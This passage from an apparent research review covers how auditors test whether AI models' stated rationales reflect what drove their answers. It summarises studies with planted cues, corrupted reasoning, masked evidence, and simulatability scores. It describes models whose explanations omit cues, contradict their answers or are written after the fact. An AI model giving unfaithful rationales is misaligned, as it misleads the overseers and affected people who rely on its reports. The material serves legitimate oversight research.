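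Despite these reservations, an auditor should store the hidden reasoning if the provider supplies it. The rationale field is part of the visible answer, so a record without the hidden reasoning would miss any cue that appears only in that reasoning. Storing it wouldn't help with the 11.8 percent of cases in which neither the hidden reasoning nor the visible answer contained a keyword.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

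A tester can also change the reasoning itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut off the written reasoning of Claude models partway, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and then checked whether the answer changed. For n questions, the result is a simple share:

dependence = (1/n) Σ 1[answer after altered reasoning ≠ answer after original reasoning]

The term in brackets is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. Young reports that the dependence Lanham and colleagues found varied substantially across tasks. The tests by Cox and by Datta, which replaced or interrupted a model's reasoning, are of the same kind.

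A high score means that the reasoning influenced the answer, but not that it gives a full account of the influences. Suppose a tester changes "a jagged dark line" in the bracket rationale to "a smooth machining mark", and the prediction flips from "cracked" to "sound". The sentence about the line clearly mattered. But the red tag may have led the model to write about a jagged line, and this test would not reveal that.

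A low score is just as hard to interpret. A rationale written after the prediction scores zero by construction, but it could still accurately report what drove the answer.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, measured how well such tests pick out unfaithful reasoning, using five sets of reasoning labelled faithful or unfaithful. They scored each test by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful cases and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On reasoning from a Qwen3 model, forcing an early answer scored between 0.505 and 0.722, and a judge model that read the reasoning scored between 0.444 and 0.673. The judges in the cue experiments had an easier task because they knew which cue to look for.

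Wang and colleagues' own detector translates the model's activations at each layer into the words they make the model more likely to write, then tracks how those words change as the reasoning proceeds. A classifier trained on labelled examples uses these changes to predict whether the reasoning is faithful. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, clearly better than the 0.655 and 0.644 of the best competing methods. It still gets about a quarter of cases wrong. It also needs labelled reasoning and access to activations, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

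### Masking the evidence a rationale cites

If a rationale cites specific inputs, a tester can remove them and see whether the answer changes. This works especially well for structured records, because a program can find and hide each cited value.

The most detailed example is Cedar, a system that Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*. Cedar runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and uses the first 18 months of a child's diabetes record to predict outcomes at 24 months, such as high blood pressure or good blood sugar control. It writes a probability first, then a table of evidence, then its reasoning in prose. The table typically has about thirty rows, each giving a feature, a visit, a value, a direction and an importance assigned by the model.

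Palacios and colleagues first checked whether the cited values were real. Of 70,246 values, only 4 failed to match the patient's chart. The check allowed some slack, so an HbA1c (a blood-sugar measure) of 7.3 in the table would have passed if the chart value was 6.9. Even so, Cedar almost never invented evidence. But it could have copied values correctly from the chart without using them in its prediction.

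To find out what the values did, the researchers hid some of them and ran the model again, on 70 records from patients with type 2 diabetes and 40 from patients with type 1. They computed

sufficiency = 1 − |p(full record) − p(cited values only)|

effect of value i = |p(full record) − p(record without i)|

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the outcome. Average sufficiency was 0.95 for both types of diabetes, so hiding everything the table left out moved the probability by only about 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because thirty values are a large part of the useful record and hiding randomly chosen values didn't move the probability much either.

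Palacios and colleagues also compared each cited value's stated importance with its measured effect. Hiding a single cited value moved the probability by 0.10 or more for only 8 percent of values in type 2 and 5 percent in type 1. But a small effect doesn't prove that a citation is false. If two test results carry the same information, the model can use one when the other is hidden, so neither will appear to matter.

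Hiding several values together avoids this problem. The researchers hid the cited values in the model's order of importance and compared the result with hiding the same number of values at random. For type 2 diabetes, hiding only the top citation moved the probability by 0.11 on average, hiding the top ten moved it by 0.32, and hiding ten random values moved it by 0.065. The ranking therefore contains information about what drives the model's predictions, even though the probability comes first and the table can't have influenced it. Random values are a weak comparison, though, because many entries in a medical record have no bearing on a given outcome. Comparing the top ten citations with the ten lowest-ranked ones would have been a harder test of the importance column.

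#### One reason among thirty

Cedar's predictions seem to rest mainly on the patient's earlier state on the outcome in question, although Palacios and colleagues conclude that they rest on many clues that support each other. In their review of 82 type 2 cases, about half of them errors, Cedar cited that earlier state in 70, usually as the first item in the table. In 64 of those 70, the prediction repeated it. In a separate test, the same base model was given only the outcome's own history and ranked patients almost as well as Cedar did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.81.

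If so, the table correctly names the main reason but overstates how much the others mattered. Thirty rows make a prediction look broadly based when it mostly amounts to "no change since last time". An auditor would learn more from a schema limited to the one or two values that mattered most, followed by a test that hides those values to see whether the prediction changes.

The direction column caused a different problem. Cedar marked evidence as increasing or decreasing risk, meaning harm to the patient. Evidence that increased risk therefore supported the prediction of a bad outcome, such as high blood pressure, but counted against the prediction of a good one, such as control of blood sugar. A program that added up the column would get the direction wrong in half the tables. Palacios and colleagues recommend the labels "supports outcome" and "opposes outcome" instead, an easy fix for any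 rationale field.

### Predicting the model's next answers

Mayne and colleagues measured how much a rationale helps someone predict the model's answers to new cases, a quantity they call normalized simulatability gain (NSG).

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer, and guesses what the first model will answer to a similar question.
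3. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation.
4. The first model answers the similar question, which settles whether the guesses were right.

With A for the share of right guesses,

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Suppose the predictor correctly guesses the model's answers for 70 of 100 new bracket photos without the rationales and 80 with them. The gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 0.33. A score of 1 means the rationales made every guess right, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made the guesses less accurate.

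Mayne and colleagues used five predictor models to test 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets and asked, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit. Each of the 7,000 pairs contained two similar cases. In most datasets, these were real records that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids the artificial edits of earlier tests, some of which produced medically impossible patients.

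Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. No explanation could have removed all the errors, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. Even a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had an NSG of 77.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the explanations.

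#### Explanations that mislead

Explanations misled every predictor in 5.8 percent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 percent for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though the principle it had cited implied that the car should continue.

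In the income dataset, explanations misled more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as difficulty putting complicated criteria into words rather than an attempt to hide bias. The moral dilemmas had by far the lowest NSG of the seven datasets, at 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for diabetes diagnosis.

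Predictors also did better with explanations given with higher stated confidence. This was only a first experiment, but if the result replicates, an auditor could treat low stated confidence as a reason to doubt the rationale as well as the prediction.

#### How much comes from self-knowledge

An explanation, such as a sensible paragraph on heart disease, might improve a predictor's guesses without reporting anything about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer.

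| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than a borrowed one, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings. But the borrowed explanations delivered about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain comes from what any competent model would have written in defence of the same answer. Such an explanation can still be true of the model under test, since models that agree on an answer may well use similar criteria, but it isn't evidence that the model found those criteria by examining its own workings.

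#### People as predictors

All of these predictors were models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answer yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge and explain their answers. They then altered each question in seven ways, for example by changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact.

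Explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 0.31 on average and a stronger one's by about 0.15. Part of this gain may come from questions on which the judges declined to guess without an explanation. On one type of question, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 0.405, which is below chance and makes sense only if some of its replies weren't guesses.

The 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4 percent of the time without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. The difference is 14 guesses out of 700 and could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People did best when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess.

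This is a small study of old models, and the judge model agreed with people's guesses only about 60 percent of the time. The study is still a reason not to assume that Mayne and colleagues' gains would carry over to a human auditor. How rationales affect people who are looking for errors is a separate question.

Hong and Roth also found that explanations written after the answer helped the judge models slightly more than reasoning written before it. The gains were 0.315 against 0.302 for the weaker judge and 0.156 against 0.149 for the stronger one. A rationale can evidently help to predict the next answer even if it played no part in producing the current one.

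### Why cue tests and prediction tests can disagree

Different tests produced Young's results, which look discouraging, and those of Mayne and colleagues, which look hopeful. Young's cue test covers only cases in which a planted cue changed the answer, and measures whether the reasoning mentions that cue. The prediction test used by Mayne and colleagues averages over ordinary variation to measure whether the stated reasons carry over to similar cases.

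The same rationales can easily pass one test and fail the other. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photos have a red tag, and the bracket model relies on the tag in those 20 and on dark lines in the other 980. Its rationales always cite dark lines. A predictor who reads them will do well, because they give the real reason for 98 percent of the photos. But when a tester adds red tags to photos of sound brackets, the model switches to "cracked" and again cites a dark line, so it never acknowledges the cue.

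A rationale can also report what drove an answer without helping readers predict the model's other answers. A model that writes "the professor recommends B, so I choose B" acknowledges the cue, but its rationale doesn't help predict what it will choose when no professor offers an opinion.

Which result matters more depends on the auditor's concern. To find out whether a model uses a particular shortcut, such as a tag, a hospital's logo or a customer's postcode, the auditor has to plant that shortcut and check whether the model's answers change. A high average NSG does not rule out rare influences. To find out how well the stated criteria describe the model's ordinary behaviour, the auditor should run a prediction test on cases from the system's own workload, since cue tests on exam questions reveal very little about that.

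### Can a rationale serve accountability if it isn't faithful?

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, argue that a rationale can be useful to an audit even if the model wrote it after the fact. They use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains and justifies its conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, which can ask questions and pass judgment. A forum can't see into a human official's mind either, so it judges the explanation the official gives. Nguyen and colleagues propose to treat an AI system the same way, as a "proxy actor", without claiming that it has moral responsibility. On this view, even a rationale written afterwards reveals the system's priorities, which auditors can trace back to the training data.

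To test the tracing, they fine-tuned three models with 9 to 12 billion parameters on short rules about fairness and cheating. One version of each model learned the original rules, and another learned inverted rules that favoured self-interest. Each version then gave an action and a reason for 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that executives had interfered with an investigation. Two researchers sorted a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them.

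Training changed the reasons the models gave. With no special instructions, the original LLaMA model mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. After training on the inverted rules, 85 percent of its reasons appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. Pixtral's share rose to about 65 percent. Qwen's reasons mostly did not shift, and about 70 percent remained moral.

The same experiment also shows why tracing is hard. When a system prompt encouraged self-interest, the original LLaMA model, which had not been trained on the inverted rules, gave self-interested reasons 85 percent of the time too. When a prompt stressed honesty and fairness, the version trained on inverted rules cited moral principles every time. These percentages are rough because each condition had only about 20 reasons, but the pattern is clear. An auditor can't tell from a self-interested rationale whether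 it came from the training data or the prompt, and a badly trained model can still give a principled one.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared wording and found that self-interest and prosocial keywords appeared with similar relative frequency in the training texts and the models' outputs, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.90. This similarity would help identify the source only if outputs matched their own training texts better than the other version's. The phrases that best separated the two versions are evidence against such a match, because their ranking in the outputs was roughly the reverse of their ranking in the training texts, with a correlation of about −0.7. The researchers acknowledge that a single model wrote all the inverted rules, so some of the similarity may reflect its style.

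The comparison with human officials is also imperfect because an official who gives a false explanation can face questions under oath, contradiction by colleagues and punishment. Those pressures are part of what makes an explanation worth hearing. No one faces them over a model's rationale unless an organisation adopts it as its own and answers for it. Nguyen and colleagues themselves found that recognising a moral rule in a rationale didn't predict that the model would follow it, and that models trained on inverted rules gave some of the most explicit and consistent justifications, which are harder to contest than vague ones.

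The argument does work for a narrower purpose, which is to give a person affected by a decision something definite to challenge. A stored rationale can do this even if it is unfaithful. If a bank refuses a loan and the recorded reason is an income below a certain threshold, the applicant can check the income and dispute the threshold. The bank has to defend that reason whether or not it drove the model's prediction.

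The model's rationale can't settle what caused the refusal. If the model responded to the applicant's postcode, an acceptable reason about income would hide the problem, and the bank would go on refusing people from the same area. Nguyen and colleagues want regulators to use rationales to reconstruct a system's logic and decide whether a failure was a technical error or a learned pattern. That requires the tests described above. The bank could change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes, or check how often the model follows its stated income threshold for the next thousand applicants.

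## Checking rationales about images

A rationale about a photo can fail by describing something the photo doesn't show or by leaving out what led the model to its prediction. Anyone who looks at the bracket photo can confirm that a dark line runs from the bolt hole to the lower edge, but they can't tell from the photo whether the line or the red tag led the model to answer "cracked". To find that out, a tester has to change the photo or the model's reasoning and run the model again.

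A rationale can describe an image accurately and still be unfaithful, in the sense of misreporting what drove the prediction. Papers on vision-language models often use "faithful" to mean accurate, calling a rationale faithful if it matches the image.

### Comparing the rationale with the photo

He and colleagues developed two scores for people who rely on a model's answer without seeing the image, such as blind users. The first, Visual Fidelity, measures how much of what an explanation states about the image is true:

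1. GPT-4o reads the question, the answer and the explanation, and writes yes-or-no questions about the visible details the explanation mentions. A "yes" always confirms the detail.
2. GPT-4o looks at the image and answers each question.
3. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

For K questions,

Visual Fidelity = (1/K) Σ 1[answer to question j is yes]

For the bracket rationale, the questions might be whether a dark line runs from the bolt hole to the lower edge and whether the line is jagged. If the line is there but smooth, the score is 0.50. None of the questions would be about the red tag, because the instructions rule out details the explanation doesn't mention.

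The second score, Contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives. It doesn't use the image. GPT-4o first masks every answer option in the explanation, since the word "noon" alone could otherwise count as support for noon. It then turns the question and each option into a statement. An entailment model, which estimates how likely a statement is to follow from a text, rates each statement against the masked explanation. If a₀ is the model's answer and the sum covers all the options, including a₀,

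Contrastiveness = P(explanation supports a₀) / Σ P(explanation supports aⱼ)

In the paper's example of the afternoon photo that a model labelled "noon", the explanation scored 0.50 for Visual Fidelity, partly because of its false claim about the shadows. The entailment model rated the explanation's support for noon at 0.98, for afternoon at 0.72, for morning at 0.01 and for dawn at almost zero. Contrastiveness is noon's share of the total, 0.98 / 1.71, or 0.57. The explanation mentions a clock without giving its time, which fits afternoon nearly as well as noon.

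The same explanation scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on three older measures designed for explanations of text. These measure whether an explanation supports the answer, adds information and agrees with common sense, and a well-written false explanation can meet all three criteria.

#### Separating right answers from wrong ones

He and colleagues tested the scores on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o, using 500 questions from each of three datasets. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday photos, MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects, and VizWiz has questions that blind and low-vision people asked about photos they took with their phones. The first three columns give the average score on right answers minus the average score on wrong ones. The last column is based on using the score as a probability that the answer is right.

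| Score | A-OKVQA | MMMU-Pro | VizWiz | ECE, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older score: supports the answer | 0.150 | 0.111 | 0.039 | 0.347 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | 0.101 | −0.001 | 0.254 |
| Product of the two | 0.301 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.234 |

On A-OKVQA and MMMU-Pro, the product separated right answers from wrong ones best. Visual Fidelity alone, which only checks the details against the image, did slightly worse than the older score. A difference in average scores also depends on how widely the scores vary, so it is a rougher measure of separation than AUROC.

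An auditor might get the same information with less computation from token probabilities. For LLaVA on A-OKVQA, the probability of the answer's first token had a difference of 0.252 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046, compared with 0.320 and 0.164 for the product. On the harder MMMU-Pro questions, token probability did much worse, with a difference of 0.055 and an ECE of 0.356, compared with 0.090 and 0.144 for the product. The rationale scores therefore helped most where token probability performed poorly, though a difference of 0.090 is small.

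The results on VizWiz were weak, and GPT-4o's right answers had lower products on average than its wrong ones. He and colleagues mainly blame the answer key. For example, GPT-4o identified one photo as downtown Toronto, but the key accepted only general descriptions such as "tall buildings". An expert reviewed 20 answers marked wrong from each model, all with Visual Fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of GPT-4o's to be valid, 5 of Qwen's and 3 of LLaVA's. This supports the explanation for GPT-4o, but the researchers didn't regrade the dataset, so it is unclear how well the scores would perform with a better key.

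Contrastiveness has another problem with open-ended questions. VizWiz has no answer options, so GPT-4o had to invent three wrong ones, and its prompt included the correct answer, which an auditor checking new photos wouldn't have. Invented options also made the score less useful on A-OKVQA, where they roughly halved the difference in score between right and wrong answers for all three models.

#### The user study

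He and colleagues then asked people to judge whether LLaVA's answers were right without seeing the photos. Half of the 100 questions from each dataset had wrong answers. Each condition had 30 participants, who judged ten answers each. They earned two dollars, plus ten cents for every correct judgment and minus ten cents for every incorrect one. They could also choose "unsure", which cost nothing. The results for A-OKVQA include a condition with a random number in place of a real score:

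| Shown with the answer | Correct judgments | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Explanation and random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Explanation and Visual Fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation and Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Explanation and product | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| Explanation and list of checked details | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |

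The first column of percentages leaves out "unsure" responses. Compared with the explanation alone, the product raised correct judgments by 11.1 percentage points and lowered belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points.

A random score alone produced ten of those 15.4 points. It seems to have made people more suspicious in general, because they also rejected more right answers and their judgments were hardly more accurate. The random score is therefore the better baseline. With the product, people judged answers correctly 10.3 points more often than with the random score, mostly because they rejected fewer right answers (13 instead of 27). They also accepted fewer wrong answers (68 of 150 instead of 76), but that difference could easily be chance.

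The list in the last row showed up to two details that GPT-4o had confirmed in the image and up to two that it hadn't. People accepted far fewer wrong answers with this list than with the Visual Fidelity number alone. On VizWiz, they judged answers correctly 69.1 percent of the time with the list, 64.7 percent with the number and 59.4 percent with the explanation alone. The list would also give an inspector who can open the photo specific details to look for.

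In a follow-up study, the same people judged each A-OKVQA answer three times, first with the answer alone, then with the explanation added, and finally with a score added. Adding the Visual Fidelity score cut "unsure" responses from 19 to 5 percent, but the share of correct judgments among the rest barely changed, from 63.4 to 63.5 percent. Showing both scores raised correct judgments from 54.8 to 64.2 percent.

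### Checking each step of the reasoning

A single score for a long rationale can hide where the error is. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, had a judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, check the reasoning step by step. The judge first describes the image, then splits the reasoning into steps and labels each one as perception or reasoning. "The line is jagged" would be a perception step, and "a jagged line suggests a crack" would be a reasoning step. The judge then compares the perception steps with the image. The result is

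Unfaithful Perception Rate = perception steps that don't match the image / all perception steps

"Unfaithful" here means inaccurate. On MMVP, a benchmark that tests visual perception, the results for four small models trained to reason at length were:

| Model | Unfaithful Perception Rate | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
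| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |

The model with the highest share of right answers misdescribed the images most often, and the model with the lowest share did so least often. Four models aren't enough to establish a trend, but an auditor can't use the share of right answers to estimate how often the rationales are accurate.

Uppaal and colleagues also tried to repair the errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged the first inaccurate perception step, the original model rewrote it in up to three attempts, and the reasoning continued from there. On HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, ThinkLite-VL's perception error rate fell from 22.0 to 7.9 percent and its accuracy rose from 55.3 to 64.3 percent. But OpenVLThinker's accuracy on MMVP fell by three points, even though its perception error rate dropped to 2.3 percent.

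The lower rates partly reflect the design, because one Claude model chose which steps needed rewriting and another graded the result. The two models agreed almost perfectly on which steps were wrong, so a detail that both misread would have passed. ThinkLite-VL's rate on MMVP fell only from 8.4 to 6.5 percent when it had to flag its own errors, but to 1.7 percent when Claude flagged them.

The repair often failed even by Claude's standard, with 2,217 of 5,532 flagged steps still wrong after three attempts. Developers who use this method should store those flags with the answer so that a reviewer can see which statements to compare with the photo.

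### Corrupting the visual steps

Some newer models choose regions of the image to enlarge with a software tool as they reason, and each crop becomes part of the input for the next step. A saved crop looks like good evidence of what the model based its answer on. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the crops influenced the answers of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner.

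They altered the finished reasoning in two tests. The first replaced each crop with a different part of the photo and left the text unchanged. In the second, GPT-4o inserted a mistake into the text and the crops stayed the same. The model being tested then gave its final answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V\* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photos, and on HR-Bench, which uses very high-resolution images.

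| Test set | DeepEyes, wrong text | DeepEyes, wrong crops | Pixel-Reasoner, wrong text | Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench | −13.1 | −1.1 | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −13.3 | −0.8 | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | −9.0 | +0.1 | −3.2 | −0.6 |

All six losses from wrong text were statistically significant, and none of the changes from wrong crops were. Replacing the crops with random noise also had little effect on average.

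The models may still have used the photo. The full image was still in the input, so a model could rely on it when the crop was wrong. The text the model wrote after seeing the original crop also stayed in place. If that text said a cart was green, the original crop might already have influenced the answer through it. The test measures only what the crop contributes after the reasoning is complete.

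The crops were often poor evidence. GPT-4o saw only the crops and judged whether they supported the model's answer. On V\* Bench, DeepEyes was right 89.0 percent of the time, but its crops supported only 50.0 percent of its answers. Pixel-Reasoner was right 87.4 percent of the time, and its crops supported 26.2 percent of its answers. A reviewer who relied on these crops would often see the wrong part of the photo or too little of it.

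Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for zooming in but not for choosing a useful region. They trained a new model with the reward

reward = correctness + format + α × sufficiency × minimality

Sufficiency is 1 if a judge model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Minimality is higher when the crops are small compared with those in the model's other attempts at the same question. Without the minimality term, the model learned to submit the entire photo as a crop, usually twice.

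The new model's crops supported 61.3 percent of its answers on V\* Bench. Corrupting the crops lowered accuracy there by a significant 3.7 points but had no significant overall effect on HR-Bench. Mistakes in the text lowered accuracy on V\* Bench far more, by 17.8 points. Better training can make the saved crops more useful to an auditor, but the answers still seem to depend mainly on the text.

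### Cues in the image and cues in the text

Planting cues tests more directly what a rationale leaves out. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used similar cues in text and in images. The models had to decide which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. The text cues were a hint, asterisks around one option and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the photo, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right positions.

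Each of the 100 questions appeared with the cue pointing to the right answer and with the cue pointing to the wrong one. The effect of a cue is

accuracy gap = accuracy with cue toward the right answer − accuracy with cue toward the wrong answer

The researchers kept only cues with a significant gap, then examined the questions that a model answered correctly with the helpful cue and incorrectly with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 sorted the reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or didn't mention it.

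Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acknowledged the cues much more often than the other models, whose rate was close to zero. But they acknowledged image cues less often than text cues, and almost never mentioned a box's thickness or an object's position. They were more likely to acknowledge a cue that pointed to the wrong answer, as with the hints on logic puzzles in the earlier text studies.

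Some of the reasoning contradicted the final answer. In one case, the reasoning described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, but the answer was that the refrigerator was closer. A program could flag such contradictions even if the reasoning never mentions the cue. They were more common when the cue was misleading, but less common with image cues, which the reasoning also mentioned least.

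#### Backgrounds and gender

Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two datasets with misleading patterns that nobody had planted for the test. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is more common among the women in the photos. The 12 models' rationales mentioned relying on the background in 41 to 94 percent of the Waterbirds cases. On CelebA, they mentioned relying on gender in 0 percent of cases for 11 models and 1 percent for the other.

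The proposed explanation is that models mention a cue if it would be a reasonable basis for the answer. They would therefore mention a lake as a clue to the type of bird more readily than a person's gender as a reason to call their hair blond. If this is right, rationales are least likely to reveal the shortcuts that an auditor would object to most.

However, Waterbirds is a better test than CelebA. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right on 93 percent of Waterbirds photos with matching backgrounds and 34 percent with mismatched ones, so the background clearly affected many of its answers. On CelebA, the figures were 91 and 88 percent, and no model had a gap above ten points. Gender probably changed few of those answers, so many of the rationales that left it out may have been faithful. Neither dataset has matched pairs of photos, so there is no way to tell which individual answers depended on the misleading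 pattern.

### Mentioning a cue doesn't mean resisting it

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that mention cues more often also follow them less often. It used questions about coloured polygons, recoloured photos, and pictures that the model had to compare for style or similarity. In one scene, the model had to name the colour of a purple eight-sided polygon. Marks in the image, a text hint or both could suggest the answer "red", but the polygon itself stayed purple.

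The marks strongly affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy. On 100 polygon scenes, the model was right 50 times without cues, 91 times when the marks pointed to the right answer and 4 times when they pointed to a wrong one.

The main comparison uses 50 scenes that this model answered correctly without cues. Each scene appeared once with misleading marks and once with those marks plus a text hint pointing to the same wrong answer.

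| Response | Marks only | Marks and text hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed answer and mentioned a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Chose the endorsed answer without mentioning a cue | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and mentioned a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted without mentioning a cue | 3 | 1 |

Adding the text hint raised errors toward the cue from 44 to 49 and cut unacknowledged errors from 40 to 6. Someone who counted only unacknowledged errors would report a huge improvement, although the model was wrong more often. The reason is clear from how the two rates are related:

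unacknowledged error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors that mention a cue)

With marks only, this is 0.88 × (1 − 4/44) = 0.80. With both cues, it is 0.98 × (1 − 43/49) = 0.12. The result can fall because the model makes fewer errors or because it mentions cues in more of them. Here it fell only because the model mentioned cues in more of its errors.

A model can disclose a cue without resisting it, because any mention of the cue counts as disclosure. For example, a model might write that the marks indicate red and choose red, or write that the marks indicate red but the polygon is purple. Both responses disclose the cue, but only the second resists it. The first is still useful to a reviewer, who can discount the answer after reading the rationale, but not to a program that stores the prediction and ignores the rationale.

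Most of the 49 wrong answers also disclosed only part of the influence. Thirty-five mentioned only the text hint, 3 mentioned only the marks, 5 mentioned both and 6 mentioned neither. Forty-one therefore did not mention the marks, about as many as before the hint was added. The drop from 40 to 6 came almost entirely from mentions of the text hint. It is unknown whether the model missed the marks or noticed them and left them out.

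#### Other models and small samples

The same comparison gave mixed results for other models. The table counts wrong answers that matched the endorsed one. The number in brackets is how many of these mentioned no cue.

| Task and model | Scenes | Marks only | Marks and text hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 (2) | 24 (0) |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 (4) | 33 (0) |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 (7) | 16 (11) |
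| Photos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 (19) | 57 (49 or 50) |
| Photos, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 (0) | 8 (2) |
| Photos, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 (12) | 27 (14) |
| Photos, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 (7) | 24 (23) |

The text hint increased errors in every row. Unacknowledged errors fell for three of the four models on polygons, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but rose for all four on photos. So more errors can come with either more or less disclosure.

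Rahimiakbar and colleagues chose the main comparison retrospectively, without a dated analysis plan. The increase from 44 to 49 is ten percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 18. After correction for all 24 comparisons in this group, the interval includes zero. The 68-point drop in unacknowledged errors is far too large to be due to chance. But the study tested one small model on 50 scenes from one artificial task, and excluded every scene that the model got wrong without cues. The results show that disclosure and errors can rise together, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

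Adding the hint also changed several things at once. Two cues may be more persuasive than one, and a written hint is easier to mention than a mark, so the experiment doesn't show that mentioning a cue makes a model more likely to follow it. Within single conditions, responses that mentioned a cue generally resisted it less often, but leaving out one model reversed the direction in six of 12 comparisons.

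In smaller tests of commercial models, the results depended heavily on the task. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna followed them in 19 of 22 picture comparisons and never mentioned them, but it resisted them in all 48 recoloured photos. Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned a cue in 40 of 49 recoloured photos and resisted it in 38 of those 40. The researchers don't rank these models, because the procedures differed and the exact versions are unknown.

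#### Asking for evidence first

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues before making its prediction. On 40 polygon scenes, this reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's unacknowledged errors from 6 to 0, but its total number of errors stayed at 39.

On 65 recoloured photos, the same prompt increased errors from 54 to 62. It also reduced the number that mentioned a cue from at least 7 to 2, even though it instructed the model to acknowledge cues. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in three. An evidence field may give a reviewer more to check, but these results give developers little reason to expect it to protect predictions from misleading cues.

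#### Copying an answer from the rationale

In another experiment relevant to interpreting corrupted reasoning, Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed 50 recoloured photos with misleading cues to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and gave it different texts to continue from before it chose an answer.

| Text supplied | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Rationale written with the misleading cues | 3 |
| Rationale written without cues | 30 |
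| Only the answer the model had given without cues | 38 |
| Rationale written without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

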